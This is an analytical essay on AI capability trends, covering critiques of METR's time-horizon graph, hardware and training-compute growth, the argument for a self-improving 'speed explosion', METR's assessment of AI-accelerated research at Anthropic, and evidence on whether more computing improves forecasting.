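The success rates are also biased because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. As agents improve, people tend to trust them with harder tasks, so a success rate that stays at 40% could hide real progress. Researchers may also avoid assigning tasks they expect the agents to fail, which makes the agents look better than they would on a random sample.

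Epoch AI avoided this problem in its November test by choosing the tasks itself. Hong reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. Few jobs resemble those at Epoch, so the result may not apply elsewhere. But a model can evidently lead on general tests and still produce work that an employer would not accept.

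### The dispute over the METR graph

Critics of METR's chart mostly accept that the models have improved. They object to what people infer from it.

Nathan Witkin makes the broadest attack in *Against the METR graph*. He argues that the chart gives almost no information about whether AI will soon replace skilled workers, because the tasks are too tidy. A program can score them all, none involves working with or against other agents, and few penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues had listed these differences from real work themselves and rated the tasks for messiness. On the messier half, no model they tested succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. The figure is now badly out of date because the models are from early 2025 or before, but the objection to tidy tasks still applies.

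METR largely agrees. It warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work, and reports that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. In other fields, METR found horizons of very different lengths but similar exponential growth. This is a fair defence of the trend, but it gives little support for treating the current length of a horizon as a measure of ordinary work.

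Witkin's other main complaint concerns the people METR timed. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks. They provided 286 successful attempts at 97 of the tasks, about three per task. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly, although it added bonuses for speed.

How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If everyone took twice as long as a typical engineer would, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would be correct. Errors that grow with the length of the task would be worse, because they would exaggerate the growth. METR estimated the lengths of 26 of its 31 longest tasks instead of timing them, and calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that look longest are especially likely to have been overestimated. To gauge the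 effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and worked backwards. This suggested that the best models' 50% horizons should be about 30% shorter, but anything from no change to a 60% reduction was plausible. Even a 60% reduction is less than one and a half doublings, or about six months of recent progress.

Witkin also suspects that models have memorised some of the answers, since about a third of the tasks in METR's largest source had public solutions. METR says only about 15% of its current set is public, and that leaving those tasks out usually changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all the difference came from a few public tasks in machine-learning research, and Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. METR suspects the model is simply very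 good at that sort of task, which would mean a few tasks can change a model's horizon by 40%.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects more to the 50% standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that unreliability has been the main problem with generative AI, and that a chart of what models do half the time doesn't measure reliable performance. METR replies that its 80% chart shows nearly the same rate of growth as its 50% chart, so it expects the same rate at higher success rates. If Ord's formula is right, the growth rates must match, because the horizon at each success rate is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. But if models keep failing a small share of easy tasks for reasons unrelated to length, the 99% horizon could stay near zero while the 50% horizon reaches a month.

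Marcus adds that much of the recent improvement probably came from tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code. The longer horizons are still real, since anyone with a long task can use the same tools, but they are weaker evidence for the benefits of larger models.

Ramez Naam compares the chart with the companies' own data. He calculates that AI completes tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure allows for impossible or ambiguous tasks. Extrapolations from METR's test overstate these lengths by factors of 41 and 33, respectively.

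Much of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project, while an expert who knows the code might need as little as a tenth of the time. METR would call a job that takes a newcomer ten hours and an expert one hour a ten-hour task, while an OpenAI researcher would call it a one-hour task. Dividing Naam's gaps by ten leaves factors of about three to four, which METR's trend would cover in about eight months.

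Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because horizons lengthen more slowly in real work. OpenAI's two sets of success rates allow a rough check. Treating the tasks in each range as if they all had its middle length, and running METR's curve through the results, gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

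The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or one doubling every five months, nearly as fast as METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly moved. Both 80% estimates lie well outside the range of the data, so they could easily be wrong, but they agree with Naam's finding that 80% horizons at OpenAI have grown slowly. If they hold, AI is coming to do long tasks some of the time at about the pace METR reports, but dependable work is improving much more slowly, as Naam and Marcus argue.

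### A week's work and a week's foresight

A task that takes a person a week needn't require looking a week ahead. Someone debugging a program may work for five days without thinking more than ten minutes ahead. They change a line, run the program, read the error and try something else. They need patience and a good memory for what has failed, but they see the result of each step almost at once and can undo any step that makes things worse.

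A decision with distant effects may also take little work. An experienced manager could choose the site for the battery factory in an afternoon, and METR would count this as a task of a few hours, though the choice would affect the company for decades. In most of METR's tasks, by contrast, the effects of a choice show up quickly and the surroundings rarely change unless the AI acts, so there is little to forecast.

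METR's horizon therefore mainly measures execution. Execution still matters to the claim that machine minds would plan better than people, because a system that loses track of its work after an hour can't carry out a five-year plan without constant help. Longer horizons remove that obstacle, but a model with a one-year horizon could still make poor planning decisions, such as choosing bad sites for factories.

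Some of METR's newer tasks come closer to testing that kind of choice. To design a useful test of AI, a researcher has to anticipate what future models will be able to do and which results would change anyone's mind. No program can immediately check whether the test is good. Newsroom America reports that models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task where the answer depends on judgement.

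The contrast with coding may persist because of how developers train the models. They can reward a model thousands of times a day for code that passes its tests, but not for a research direction whose value becomes clear only after two years. Barak and Edelman expected this difficulty in 2022, when they argued that developers would train powerful systems mainly on short tasks. METR's results show that systems trained largely on quick, checkable work can learn to finish long tasks of the same sort. It is much less clear whether they also learn to make good choices when the results arrive late, and a test made of self-contained software problems can't settle that question.

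## Moore's law and the other hardware trends: what has grown and whether it will continue

The claim that foresight and planning will grow with hardware assumes that hardware will keep growing. People use the name "Moore's law" for at least five hardware trends, and their rates differ greatly.

| Trend | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Nvidia's AI chips) | 1.39-fold | 2.1 years | 2016 to 2024 |
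| Speed of a single processor | 1.035-fold | 20 years | 2015 to 2018 |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years | 2023 to 2025 |
| Energy efficiency of AI chips | 1.4-fold | 2 years | up to 2024 |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5-fold | 5 months | 2020 to 2026 |

Training compute has grown much faster than the other hardware measures because it depends on how many chips companies buy and how long they run them, as well as how good the chips are.

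### Transistors and processor speed

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. The 33-million-fold rise between 1972 and 2022 that Thorstad cites is 25 doublings in 50 years, which matches Moore's revised rate.

AI chips have kept pace with Moore's law only by using more silicon per chip. Nvidia's P100, from 2016, has 15.3 billion transistors, and its Blackwell chip, from 2024, has 208 billion, a doubling every 2.1 years. But Blackwell consists of two pieces of silicon side by side, each close to the largest area that chipmaking machines can print at once. The number of transistors per piece has doubled every 2.9 years.

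Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also made each processor faster. The power a chip uses, nearly all of which turns into heat, is roughly

number of transistors × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where capacitance is the charge a transistor needs per volt, and clock speed is the number of steps the processor takes each second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by 30%. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, each has 30% less capacitance, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. On their own, these changes would double the heat (2 × 0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 2). If the voltage also falls by 30%, its square halves and the heat stays the same. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described this in 1974, and for three decades each generation of chips could be faster than the last without running much hotter.

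Around 2005, engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage, because at very low voltages a transistor doesn't switch off completely and leaks current. Intel sold a 3.8-gigahertz processor in 2004 and cancelled its planned 4-gigahertz version. Two decades later, its fastest desktop chips reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts. Chipmakers have since used most of their extra transistors to put more processors on each chip. According to John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture*, the performance of a single processor grew by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003 but by only 3.5% a year after 2015. Some later chips have improved faster than that, but still far more slowly than before 2003.

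A machine planner that examines a thousand separate plans should gain much more from new hardware than one that works through a single long chain of reasoning, where each step needs the result of the one before.

AI chips suit work that can run in parallel, and they have improved more than their transistor counts would suggest. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimates that their speed has grown by 36% a year and attributes this partly to designs specialised for AI. Epoch AI found that raw operations per second rose by only about 20% a year. The rest of the growth came from circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once and from using less precise numbers.

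Some of these gains are hard to repeat. Chips that once used 16 bits for each number can now use four, and two more halvings would leave one. A chip that already devotes most of its area to AI arithmetic can't gain much more from specialising in it.

### What a dollar and a watt buy

Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by the amount buyers spent on them. After inflation, price-performance rose by 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth measured over a short period can be misleading, since price-performance rose at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation.

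A longer comparison gives the same average. Nvidia's GB300, a 2025 version of Blackwell, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That is about 37 times the performance per dollar, an average gain of 49% a year over nine years.

These figures use the speeds on the chips' specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach. They also depend on whether a chip's price includes the chipmaker's profit. Epoch AI counts what Google pays to have its TPU v6e made, but the price of Nvidia's GB300 includes Nvidia's profit. On that basis, a dollar appears to buy two and a half times as much computing on the TPU v6e as on the GB300. If competitors forced Nvidia to cut its prices, measured price-performance would jump without any chip getting better.

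Energy efficiency has grown a little more slowly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for the leading chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the efficiency of whole AI supercomputers improved 1.34-fold a year. Since the leading machines' performance grew about 2.5-fold a year, their power use had to grow 1.9-fold a year, doubling every 13 months.

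### How much of the growth came from spending

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Combined with the 1.49-fold annual gain in price-performance, this would increase compute 5.2-fold a year, very close to the measured rate. After four years at these rates, higher spending would multiply training compute by 150, and better price-performance would multiply it by five. Spending therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale because the two factors multiply.

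Estimates of the rise in costs vary. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) used cloud rental prices for chips and found that costs grew 2.6-fold a year (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 3.2). At that rate, higher spending would account for a smaller share, two-thirds, of the 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute since 2018.

Epoch AI has also divided up the growth since 2018 without using prices at all:

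| Source of growth in training compute | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |

The shares come from the logarithms of the three rates. Moore's law alone would have produced very little of the recent growth in training compute. If a company had kept its number of chips and length of training at 2018 levels, its training compute would have grown only 1.41-fold a year from faster chips, doubling every two years. After eight years, the company would have had 16 times as much, compared with about 90,000 times as much at the full rate of 4.17-fold a year.

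### The limits on each trend

Despite manufacturing processes having names such as "2 nanometre", the gates that switch current in the newest transistors are still roughly 12 to 16 nanometres long. Doubling density by shrinking alone means making every dimension about 30% shorter, so six more doublings would cut a 12-nanometre gate to 1.5 nanometres, or about six silicon atoms. Electrons would leak through the gate long before it got that short. So chipmakers have begun to add transistors by stacking them or placing more silicon side by side, but every added transistor also adds heat and cost.

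Energy efficiency may have more room to improve. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient before reaching basic limits. At one doubling every two years, that would take about 15 years.

Moving data is a more immediate problem than calculating with it. The GB300 can do 200 times as much arithmetic as the P100 but can read its memory only about 11 times as fast, and faster arithmetic doesn't help a processor that is waiting for data. Large training runs also need thousands of chips to keep exchanging results. Engineers have coped well so far. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

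Factories have had trouble with the same parts. Epoch AI found that in 2025 there were enough processors, but fast memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, were scarce. Suppliers can relieve shortages like these by building more production lines. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google's chips as in the second quarter. Still, the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023.

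Training runs can't go on getting longer either. A developer who waits before starting can use better chips and methods, so a very long run will lose to a shorter one that starts later and finishes on the same day. Suppose that the computing a developer can use each month, after allowing for better methods, grows by a factor *G* each year, and that a run keeps the chips and methods it started with. The best length for a run is then

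1 / ln *G* years

If *G* is 3.8, the limit on the length of a training run is nine months. Epoch AI also puts it at about nine months and expects the leading models to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If they stopped lengthening, growth of fivefold a year would fall to about 3.6-fold.

Even 3.6-fold growth is faster than the 2.5-fold growth in the supply of chips. Developers can make up the difference for a while by putting a larger share of the world's AI chips into each run, but that share can't exceed 100%.

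Electric power sets another limit. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. If their power use kept doubling every 13 months, it would pass 500 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of the United States, in under ten years. This trend will have to slow well before then, though perhaps not immediately, since a gigawatt data centre takes only about two years to build. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

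Money may run short sooner. If costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost more than $500 billion in five years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan up to $740 billion of capital spending this year, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Tom's Hardware puts their total for 2025 at about $410 billion.

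The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, which means they spend more than they take in and have to draw on savings or raise money from investors. The $3 trillion covers future spending by five companies and includes leases of up to 30 years. A company that has signed a long lease can't easily cut back if its AI products earn less than expected, but lenders and shareholders can refuse to pay for the next data centre.

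Companies plan to raise spending about 1.8-fold this year. Combined with the 1.49-fold gain in price-performance, that would increase the computing power they buy 2.7-fold, close to the recent growth in chip sales. If spending stayed level, the computing power they buy would grow only 1.49-fold a year. Epoch AI expects the current trends to continue through 2030. That seems plausible for the supply of chips, provided investors remain willing to fund it, but less plausible for fivefold growth in training compute, which depends on longer training runs and an ever larger share of the chips.

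### If the researchers ran on the chips

All these rates are based on people doing most of the research. In *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff argued that progress could become much faster once machines did the work. The philosopher David Chalmers called this a "speed explosion" in *The Singularity* (2010).

Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that machine minds as able as human engineers take over the work of designing them. After two years they have built computers twice as fast, and they now run on those computers themselves. Two years' worth of thinking takes them only one year, so the next doubling comes after one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. The total time is

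2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The series has infinitely many terms, but the time elapsed after *n* doublings is 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years, which is always less than four. The first ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain in speed, would take just under four years instead of the usual twenty.

Infinite speed is impossible, so at least one of the assumptions must fail. Chalmers accepted that physical limits would eventually stop the process. The argument matters even if it holds for only ten doublings. But it concerns only speed, and a machine that thinks a thousand times faster is not necessarily wiser, as Vinge's example of the fast-thinking dog suggests.

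Thorstad objects to the wider idea that machines would improve themselves at an accelerating rate for a long time. He argues that such growth would be so extraordinary that its supporters need to provide strong evidence for it. He doubts it partly because good ideas become harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

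This evidence weakens the speed argument less than it seems to. Bloom and colleagues' figures cover about 43 years, or some 21 doublings, so an 18-fold rise means each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the last. In the speed argument, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, which more than compensates, so the whole series would take 4.7 years instead of four. Harder ideas would stop the acceleration only if each doubling needed at least twice as much research as the one before. That could happen as transistors approach the size of atoms, but it hasn't been the pattern so far.

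Thorstad also objects that one slow part can hold up a whole process, and this objection is stronger. A silicon wafer spends about three months or more in the factory however quickly the chip was designed, and a new factory takes years to build. Engineers developing a new manufacturing process have to repeatedly make test chips, measure them and adjust the machines. If half of the original two-year doubling time is spent waiting for steps like these, even infinitely fast thinking would only cut it to one year.

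Solomonoff wrote when each new processor was much faster than the last. Clock speeds have since stopped rising, so doubling the hardware now mainly allows twice as many machine researchers to work at once. They may duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. Twice as many researchers might therefore make progress only 1.41 times as fast, to take an illustrative figure.

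| Assumptions | Time for the first ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Machines don't speed up the research | 20 years |
| The speed argument as stated | 4 years |
| Each doubling needs 14% more research than the last | 4.7 years |
| Each doubling speeds up research only 1.41-fold | 6.6 years |
| Half of the original two years is unavoidable waiting | 12 years |
| The last three assumptions together | 14.6 years |

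With all three changes, machine researchers would still save more than five years out of twenty, but there would be no explosion, because each doubling would take at least a year. The result depends most on the waiting time, and machines would probably find some way to shorten that too, perhaps by replacing some test chips with simulations. Thorstad also points to physical limits such as heat and the size of atoms, which could end the series well before ten doublings. His other main objection is that even large gains in computing may bring only small gains in intelligence.

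### METR's study of research at Anthropic

AI models already do some of the work of AI researchers. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined whether this was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about 15 interviews, staff surveys and the company's data on computing and unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to extracts on the blog thezvi. The main public evidence is an index combining scores on many tests, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

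That interval understates the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Outsiders can't check much of this because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic and METR agree, though, that AI was mainly helping human researchers and was not yet contributing very significantly on its own to the most important stages of training.

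METR is much more confident about hardware, and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Anthropic's models therefore began to improve about twice as fast without a matching change in the growth of their training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ability grows in step with hardware.

Hardware may still limit how much AI can speed up research, since researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments on computers. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out the size of this effect from Anthropic's report that its staff were producing eight times as much code per person as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model puts the gain in a researcher's output at

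8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Research at the company would speed up less than its researchers' output would. Kwa uses a suggestion by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of research depends on researchers' output raised to the power 0.55 and on the amount of computing raised to the power 0.45. With the same computers, research would go 1.8 times as fast if researchers got 2.8 times as much done, and about 3.5 times as fast if they got ten times as much done.

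Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, because AI may write longer code for the same job, or people may ask it for programs they barely need. People's impressions of their own speed aren't reliable either. In an earlier METR trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. For reasons like these, Kwa lowers the central estimate of the gain in researchers' output to about 2.5.

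METR's study covers software and models, so it doesn't show that AI is speeding up the design or manufacture of chips, which the speed argument requires. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also warned that the acceleration may apply only to tasks that a computer can grade. A computer can grade parts of chip design by checking whether a circuit gives the right answers. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to remove unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. But manufacturing the improved chip still takes as long as usual.

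Better models could also earn their owners more money to spend on hardware. That money would help pay for the data centres that Alphabet and Meta can't fund from their current income. It would buy more chips of the kinds factories already make, but wouldn't necessarily bring the next generation any sooner.

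## Whether more computing buys more foresight

The strict claim about how growth in computing carries over to foresight and planning is that if computing doubles at a steady rate, so does ability. A weaker claim is that each doubling of computing adds the same fixed amount to ability. People easily confuse the two because both predict steady progress while hardware keeps growing, but the results soon differ enormously. In the table, computing doubles every two years, ability starts at 100 on some scale, and the fixed amount is 10.

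| Years | Computing | Ability if it doubles too | Ability if each doubling adds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 200 | 110 |
| 10 | 32 | 3,200 | 150 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 200 |
| 40 | about 1 million | about 105 million | 300 |

Ability could also double less often than computing does. If ability doubled each time computing quadrupled, it would reach 3,200 after twenty years. That is far below 102,400, but the growth would still be exponential, which would satisfy most people who expect hardware trends to carry over.

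Whether machine ability has kept up with computing depends on the scale used to measure ability. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chess Elo ratings are logarithmic, and a player with a 400-point lead should score ten points for every one the opponent scores. A program that gains 100 rating points a year therefore improves linearly in rating, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow about 1.8-fold a year.

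### Why ability might lag behind

In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier disputed the claim that hardware growth would carry over to machine minds. Around 1990, his laptop took about an hour to index its files for searching. Ten years later, his laptop was faster in every respect but had to run overnight to do the same job. One reason was that the work of handling data often grows faster than the amount of data. Another was that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks. Lanier also blamed what he called brittleness, meaning that a small mistake can break a large program, and said that programmers in a hurry keep adding new code that doesn't quite fit the old code. He saw no evidence that hardware would improve fast enough under Moore's law to overcome these problems without new ideas.

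The indexing example is weaker than it sounds, because a bigger disk holds more files and the extra computing went into indexing them. Language models have also weakened the argument about brittleness, because programmers don't write a model's abilities line by line. Developers can run much the same training program with more text and more chips, and get a model that does things its predecessor couldn't. This approach was a new idea of the sort Lanier thought was missing. Faster chips alone didn't produce it, which supports him in one respect.

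Walsh borrows Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster but still can't play chess. In people, he argues, intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which faster circuits may not shorten. He was arguing only against runaway growth in machine intelligence, and expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) replies that a machine might have better mental representations than people, as well as faster ones, and that a machine copied from a human brain would start with a human mind rather than a dog's. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Yampolskiy answers six of Walsh's arguments and leans towards expecting runaway growth.

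The dog argument applies much better to inference compute than to training compute. Giving a trained model more time on a question is like giving the dog longer to think, but training a new model with more compute changes the model's knowledge and its representation of the world, which is closer to breeding a different animal.

Ramez Naam has argued that the difficulty of designing more intelligent minds can grow faster than computing power. If designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes work proportional to *N*², a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a machine only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. The new machine would be about 70% as intelligent as its designer, so each generation would be less intelligent than the last.

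The writer Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the machine could copy itself and get a successor 100% as intelligent. Branwen's more important reply is that Naam assumes computing power stays fixed. If computing power doubles every two years and difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, intelligence still doubles every four years. Its growth slows to a fixed amount per period only if difficulty rises exponentially, with each extra point of intelligence multiplying the work by the same factor. Naam thinks such a rise is quite possible. Walsh makes a similar point about problems whose difficulty rises even faster than exponentially, though he grants that AI mostly uses rules of thumb that avoid the worst cases.

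Branwen also points out that mathematical results about difficulty describe how fast the work grows, not how fast a given machine does it. One planner can be a thousand times faster than another even if the work grows at the same rate for both. Diminishing returns also haven't prevented large effects in the past. A cat has 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, and a person has 113 times as many as a cat. Branwen thinks each added neuron probably brought less than the last, yet people have remade the planet. This is a good reason not to infer from diminishing returns that machines can't matter much, but ability may still grow far more slowly than computing.

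Limited data could also cap what computing can learn. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the errors that language models make when predicting text:

error = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters in the model, *D* is the amount of training text, and *E*, *A* and *B* are constants. Adding parameters without adding text shrinks only the middle term. *E* plays the same role as irreducible error in forecasting.

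Machines learning to forecast have plenty of text about the world but few outcomes to learn from. A company that buys more chips must still wait a year for another year of elections, wars and bankruptcies. AlphaZero could generate its own practice games of chess, but a forecasting system can't rerun an American election to get more practice.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives some idea of how much the available evidence limits today's systems. It tested eight models on 287 questions as of July 1, 2026, and let them search about 20 million archived news pages and a filtered version of the web. On 76 of the questions, the models' forecasts were on average worse than answering 50%, with or without research. In one case, the models followed published forecasts of a film's opening takings that were too high. With more computing, they would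 have found the same forecasts. Other failures were mistakes that a better model might avoid, such as applying a fact about one coin's production schedule to a different coin.

### What computing has bought in five fields

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) examined how performance varied with computing power in two games and three practical fields. In all five, computing power had to grow exponentially to produce steady gains.

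| Field | Gain with ten times the computing | Share of the variation that computing explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Temperature three days ahead | error 0.33°F smaller | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Drilling for oil (BP) | success rate up 43 percentage points | 85% |

These results fit the weaker claim on the scales Thompson and colleagues used. In chess, though, a gain of 242 Elo points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about four. Measured by those odds, chess ability has grown exponentially along with computing power, at about 60% of its growth rate.

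Weather is the only one of the five fields that involves forecasting events. The US weather agency's computing power grew 48% a year, so a tenfold increase took about six years. The average error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, or about a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in computing. On the trend lines that Thompson and colleagues fitted, forecasting one more day ahead added about half a degree to the error in 2017. A third of a degree is then worth about two-thirds of a day, so ten times the computing let forecasters see roughly 16 hours further at the same accuracy. This is about what one would expect from the pinball table. The straight-line trend also can't continue forever, because nine more tenfold increases would bring the three-day error to zero.

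The percentages in the last column probably overstate computing's contribution. Over the decades, faster computers arrived together with better programs, more satellites and more experienced engineers, and a comparison with computing alone attributes their combined effect to computing. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that extra computing helps, but that doesn't establish how much it helps. They themselves mention a study in which a modern chess program, on an ordinary 1994 computer, would have played about as well as Kasparov, while Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to reach that level.

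Two of the fields also have little data. The protein figure comes from five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers that Thompson and colleagues checked reported how much computing they used. The oil figure covers a single company and is adjusted for the fact that companies drill the easy wells first. That rate of improvement also can't continue for long, because three rises of 43 percentage points would take the success rate above 100%.

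### Training compute and forecasting accuracy

The only direct comparison of training compute with accuracy on world events dates from the start of ForecastBench, when Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that models' Brier scores fell by about 0.028 for each tenfold increase in training compute. The correlation was only just significant (p = 0.046). They projected that models would match superforecasters, who scored 0.096, at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10²⁶ to almost 10²⁹. If compute grew fivefold a year, it would take more than four years to cross that range.

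This too is the weaker claim, that each multiplication of computing brings a fixed gain. Here the trend line must bend, because otherwise a model trained with about 2,500 times the compute of the projected crossing point would have perfect foresight. If training compute grew fivefold a year, that would happen about five years after the crossing.

Events since then don't test the projection well. When the Forecasting Research Institute reported probable parity in July 2026, the top-ranked system was Cassi's scaffold, whose score reflects much more than training compute. The 2024 models also differed in age, data and methods, any of which could explain part of the trend. A proper test would compare models of different sizes using the same methods and tools on the same questions.

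More capable models do worse at some forecasts. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave 27 models the early, rising part of simulated epidemics in which a public-health measure later brought infections down. The models had to give a range of likely values for up to 210 steps ahead. Models that scored higher on Epoch AI's general capability index tended to forecast worse (a correlation of −0.62). When the numbers rose in a straight line before a similar fall, more capable models tended to forecast better (+0.61).

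The same pattern appeared in 1,339 real measles seasons in the United States between 1928 and 1962. More capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead but worse ones 20 weeks ahead. Their forecasts captured the exponential growth in cases but extended it too far, so the top of the forecast range was much too high when the outbreak ended. Yes-or-no questions with a single threshold hid the problem, because a forecast of a million cases counts the same as a forecast of a thousand if both are above the threshold.

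A general index doesn't measure computing, but Merrill and colleagues also compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The larger model made worse long-range epidemic forecasts, and the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant also made the forecasts worse. That training made the error at least ten times as large on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger.

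Missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the models' errors. When forecasting prices in Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation, but it still followed the trend and gave a middle estimate about seven million times too high. Naming the country and the date removed the problem for Covid-19 but not for hyperinflation. The score penalises errors by their raw size, so a few huge overestimates can outweigh many small improvements. That makes the pattern look more general than it is, but raw size also matters to anyone who uses such a forecast to order vaccines or print banknotes. On these questions extra capability reduces accuracy, which counts against both versions of the transfer claim.

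### More computing for each question

Developers can also use more inference compute on each forecast, most simply by repeating the forecast and averaging the answers. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that averaging ten forecasts from GPT-5.1 improved its Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. If the ten forecasts were independent, averaging them removed nine-tenths of the random noise, so even a million forecasts would lower the score by only about another 0.001.

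The same limit applies to simulated futures. Comet, a model described in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), generates many possible medical histories for a patient and counts how many include, say, a heart attack. Twenty histories can only give probabilities in steps of 5%, which is too coarse for a disease with a 1% risk. If Comet's own probability for a disease is 10%, an estimate from 100 histories will typically be off by three percentage points, and one from 10,000 by 0.3. Generating the larger set takes a hundred times as much computing and doesn't correct any error in the 10% itself.

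A model can instead use the extra computing to reason for longer. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news of January to March 2026 to AI agents day by day. The agents had to answer 330 questions, such as who would become prime minister of Nepal. GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its reasoning effort rose to the second-highest of five settings, but the highest setting brought no further gain.

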